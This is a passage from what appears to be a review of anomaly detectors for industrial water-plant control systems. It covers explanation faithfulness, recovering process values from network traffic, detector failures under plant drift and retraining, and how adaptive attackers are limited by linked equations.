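Faithfulness needs a different test, in which an engineer replaces the readings named in the explanation with normal values and runs the detector again. If the alarm remains, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Koistinen and colleagues describe KEC, an explanation method that approximates a graph network with a linear model near the current input. KEC's inventors did measure faithfulness on SWaT, and found that it preserved the network's behaviour better than earlier methods did.

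A language model can also be the detector, as in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026). The model detected attacks roughly as well as strong conventional classifiers, and it listed specific parts of its input as evidence for each decision. Those parts may not be what determined the decision, but an engineer could test this by deleting them and checking whether the decision changes.

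During an attack, an operator may not care whether an explanation is faithful as long as it leads to the right device. Readable equations are not guaranteed to do that either, and GeCo's alarms were on average half a link away from the attacked component. Faithfulness matters more after a false alarm, when there is no attacked device to find. An engineer can tell from a broken equation which prediction or threshold to correct. A fluent account of an attack that never happened could send the operator to inspect a healthy pump and leave the detector's fault uncorrected.

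## Missing measurements, plant changes and hidden attacks

Most of the detectors compared so far learned from one recording of a plant and then looked for anomalies in another, often made only days later. A working plant is harder to monitor because some quantities are not measured, equipment ages, and operators change settings.

A formula can't check a quantity that nobody measures. Nijsse and colleagues mined seven rules from WADI that link a pump or valve to a flow, and these covered 3 of the 14 attacks. They found no reliable tank balance, because the testbed does not meter how much water its consumers draw. Gaps like this also help to explain the low counts in Cho's audit of mined invariants. GeCo detected 11 of the 14 WADI attacks, probably in part because its equations can use any signals that move together and don't need a complete balance. A neural network can also use such signals,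 but neither method can detect an attack that leaves every recorded signal looking normal.

### Recovering values from network traffic

Some values exist but never reach the detector. PLCs exchange readings with each other, but the historian stores only samples of what they forward to it. On SWaT, more than 95% of the messages that carry process values travel between controllers and are not recorded in the historian. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PVParser, a program that extracts these values from a passive copy of the traffic.

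Each message is a string of bytes whose layout depends on the plant, and a 129-byte message can be split into fields in about 10³⁸ ways. PVParser first finds messages that repeat at regular intervals. It then searches for a split that makes sense for the whole message and produces values that match the historian's records. If four neighbouring bytes decode to 2.47, 2.48 and 2.46 at the same times as the historian records those flows for FIT101, they probably hold the FIT101 reading.

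PVParser correctly located 35 of the 36 historian signals that varied on SWaT. In the traffic between the stage 2 PLC and the others, it recovered 12 of the 13 values that two experts had identified by hand. It missed the state of valve MV301, which never changed during the recording.

Sheng and colleagues then tested whether the extra values help GeCo and PASAD. The published SWaT attacks lack matching traffic and historian logs, so they constructed their own attack traces from normal recordings and values typical of SWaT's attacks. In two scenarios, the attacker falsifies values sent between controllers. In the other two, the historian also keeps showing normal-looking values, so the operator and the controllers see different versions of the plant. The last column for each detector adds a check that keeps a doubtful alarm only if the two versions of a value disagree. The F1 scores were:

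| Scenario | PASAD, historian only | PASAD, with recovered values | PASAD, with check | GeCo, historian only | GeCo, with recovered values | GeCo, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor value | 0.750 | 0.919 | 0.993 | 0.819 | 0.859 | 0.995 |
| False actuator value | 0.857 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.858 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| Two versions of a sensor | 0.154 | 0.930 | 0.992 | 0.777 | 0.880 | 1.000 |
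| Two versions of an actuator | 0.803 | 0.864 | 0.993 | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.973 |

PASAD gained most, because it had almost completely missed one of the attacks. The recovered values alone raised GeCo's F1 by at most 0.103, but its first alarm came 2 to 35 seconds after the attack began instead of 8 to 65. Checking that two copies of the same reading agree helped GeCo more than the recovered values did in three of the four scenarios, and this rule is very easy to understand.

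These scores are not comparable with those on SWaT's recorded attacks. Judging by the published figures, attacks fill roughly half of each constructed recording, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score about 0.6 or more. The test included no deep detector that uses process values, so it doesn't show which family of detectors would benefit more. PVParser needs unencrypted traffic and historian records, and it can only recover values that some device transmits.

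### Where detection fails

A detector can also miss an attack when it has all the relevant signals. Shi and colleagues examined the residuals of five detectors on three testbeds to find out why. They considered three possible causes: the detector's baseline for normal residuals is out of date, the attack leaves little trace in the residuals, or the alarm threshold is badly set.

An outdated model of normal operation can hide an attack completely. Suppose a residual averaged 0 during training, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its average has since drifted to 0.5. Normal operation now looks abnormal because it is five standard deviations from the old average. An attack that lowers the residual by 0.5 returns it to 0, so the attack looks more normal than normal operation does. Measured against the new average, the attack would be five standard deviations away.

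The numbers in the table show how often a randomly chosen attack moment scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one, before any update. Random scoring would give 0.5. The words in the table name the most likely problem, judging by what happened when Shi and colleagues updated the description of normal residuals or changed the threshold.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814, bad threshold | 0.450, outdated picture | 0.889, good ranking |
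| FuSAGNet | 0.848, outdated picture | 0.458, outdated picture | 0.897, good ranking |
| TranAD | 0.428, weak evidence | 0.583, outdated picture | 0.907, good ranking |
| NSIBF | 0.836, bad threshold | 0.886, good ranking | 0.838, good ranking |
| GeCo | 0.887, good ranking | 0.675, weak evidence | 0.865, good ranking |

Shi and colleagues do not attribute any missed attack to a single cause, and some of the labels are approximate. GDN's false alarms on SWaT, for example, came partly from the threshold and partly from an outdated model of normal operation.

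Updating helped a great deal on WADI, where it raised GDN's score from 0.450 to 0.785. But on SWaT it lowered GeCo's score from 0.887 to 0.518, almost to chance. GeCo's residuals on SWaT had stayed close to their training level, so there was little to correct, and updating during a long attack can make a detector treat the attack as normal operation.

Updating only the detectors whose residuals had clearly grown gave the best average, 0.809, compared with 0.759 for updating all of them and 0.751 for updating none. Shi and colleagues chose which detectors to update using the whole test recording, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. The same rule worked poorly on short batches from a distillation plant, where updating improved results on only 5 of the 17 recordings the rule selected.

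GeCo therefore had the most stable residuals on SWaT but ranked attacks worse on WADI than the updated networks did. The weaker ranking on WADI may be due more to the common score Shi and colleagues used than to GeCo, whose own alarm rule raised no false alarms on WADI.

A better model of normal operation doesn't guarantee better detection. Shi and colleagues retrained a small part of GDN on HAI and cut its error on normal data by 27.3%. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when they recalculated the reference for normal residuals using the new model, but rose to 0.593 when they kept the old one.

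### When set points move or equipment ages

None of the water plant experiments included a deliberate change to the plant between training and testing, so the likely effects of such a change have to be inferred from how each detector works.

One of the 33 expert rules for SWaT is

LIT301 < 790 ⇒ MV201 open

If engineers lower the level at which the PLC opens the valve from 800 to 750 millimetres, the rule breaks in every cycle while the level falls from 790 to 750. Changing the rule's boundary from 790 to 740 stops the false alarms. In a mined rule set, many rules may share this boundary, so correcting it once repairs all of them. But some mined rules only describe how the plant happened to run, and the new set point may break those too. With thousands of rules, mining them again is probably easier than finding the ones that no longer hold.

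GeCo's equation for the first tank contains no set points, so it would still hold after such a change. Its equations for valves and pumps might not, because a command may depend on a set point that has changed.

If the ageing flow meter FIT101 starts to read 10% low, it records a true inflow of 2.5 cubic metres an hour as 2.25, and the tank equation predicts a rise of 0.441 millimetres a second instead of 0.489. With the drift term of 0.4 from the earlier worked example, this error of 0.048 would probably go unnoticed. If it did cause alarms, an engineer could replace the coefficient 0.192 with 0.192/0.9 = 0.213.

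Refitting is also quick if the inputs stay the same. Wolsing and colleagues report that one fit on SWaT takes about four seconds, so refitting all 48 equations would take about three minutes, compared with 15 hours for the full search.

An engineer can't correct a neural network this way, because no single weight represents the set point or the meter. But retraining can be fast. Nijsse and colleagues trained a small autoencoder for SWaT in 17 seconds on an ordinary computer. The slow part is recording enough normal operation after the change. Refitting GeCo's equations also requires that data, but correcting them by hand does not.

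Authorised changes cause a different problem for SRLR. If an engineer raises the grid controller's proportional gain from 2.1 to 2.5, SRLR correctly detects that the controller has changed and raises an alarm. The engineer can put the new gain into the formula, but only someone who knows about the work order can tell the change from an attack.

SWaT also provides a real case of ageing. Nijsse and colleagues attribute a shift in its chemical analysers' readings to used-up reagents and dirty probes. Their autoencoder had an F1 of 0.27 when it included those readings and a scaling error greatly magnified six constant signals. Removing the analysers and fixing the error together raised F1 to 0.756, so how much of the low score was due to ageing is unknown. Ageing can also affect readable rules, since five of the 33 expert rules compare an analyser's reading with a fixed number.

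### Short, contaminated or outdated training data

GeCo needs only about 75% of the SWaT training data, or 4.3 days. Wolsing and colleagues trained it on growing portions of the data and found that, after this point, its equations changed little and its detection scores levelled off. An operator can decide when to stop collecting training data by measuring how much the equations change, which requires no recorded attacks.

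Adding two attacks to the training data lowered GeCo's F1 but also reduced its false alarms, by 10 on SWaT and 18 on HAI. GeCo raised only 4 and 8 false alarms in the main comparison, so the baseline in this test must have raised more. Wolsing and colleagues suspect that very clean data makes GeCo too sensitive, but they could not confirm it. These experiments varied the amount and quality of data from an unchanged plant, so they don't show how well GeCo works when the plant changes.

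Changes in a plant's communication links, like changes in its equipment, can cause false alarms. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, simulated a plant with wired and wireless links and measured the time between messages. On one link, messages arrived every 100 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.02 milliseconds over a cable and 0.67 over a disturbed wireless channel. A detector that allowed deviations of up to 0.1 milliseconds, five times the cable's standard deviation, would flag almost nine in ten of the wireless messages if the delays were normally distributed. Late messages can also cause false alarms in readable detectors, as delayed readings did with SRLR.

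Lenz and colleagues also tried a large language model as a detector, hoping to avoid setting any parameters. Monitoring all of SWaT at once needed more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory they had. When they monitored each stage separately, the model raised alarms almost constantly in all but one stage, and they could not work out why.

The usual advice is to keep checking and retraining the model. Koistinen and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of false alarms, because a rise can be an early sign that the model no longer fits. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) proposes a separate test for lasting changes, which suspends anomaly alarms until the model has been retrained. This would prevent a flood of false alarms after a planned change, but it is risky on a plant under threat. A long attack can look like a lasting change, and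 the detector would then stop raising alarms and learn the attack as normal. Requiring an engineer to confirm the change first would reduce that risk.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

In published tests, attackers who adapted to data-driven process detectors misled several of them. Readable rules can limit the damage without preventing it. When Nijsse and colleagues made tampered training data satisfy their mined rules, the tampering was about half as effective.

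Wolsing and colleagues argue that GeCo's linked equations protect live readings in a similar way. A false value for FIT101 has to fit both its own equation and the one for LIT101, and LIT101 may appear in further equations. They conclude that, because most signals are connected, an attacker would have to falsify nearly all of them consistently to stay hidden.

They did not test this against an attacker who knew the equations. As support, they note that GeCo detected attacks on several signals at once in SWaT, WADI and HAI, but those recordings predate GeCo. The links also show which signals depend on each other, but not how large a false value can be before an equation raises an alarm. Signals without links, such as the backup pump P102, get no protection from the others.
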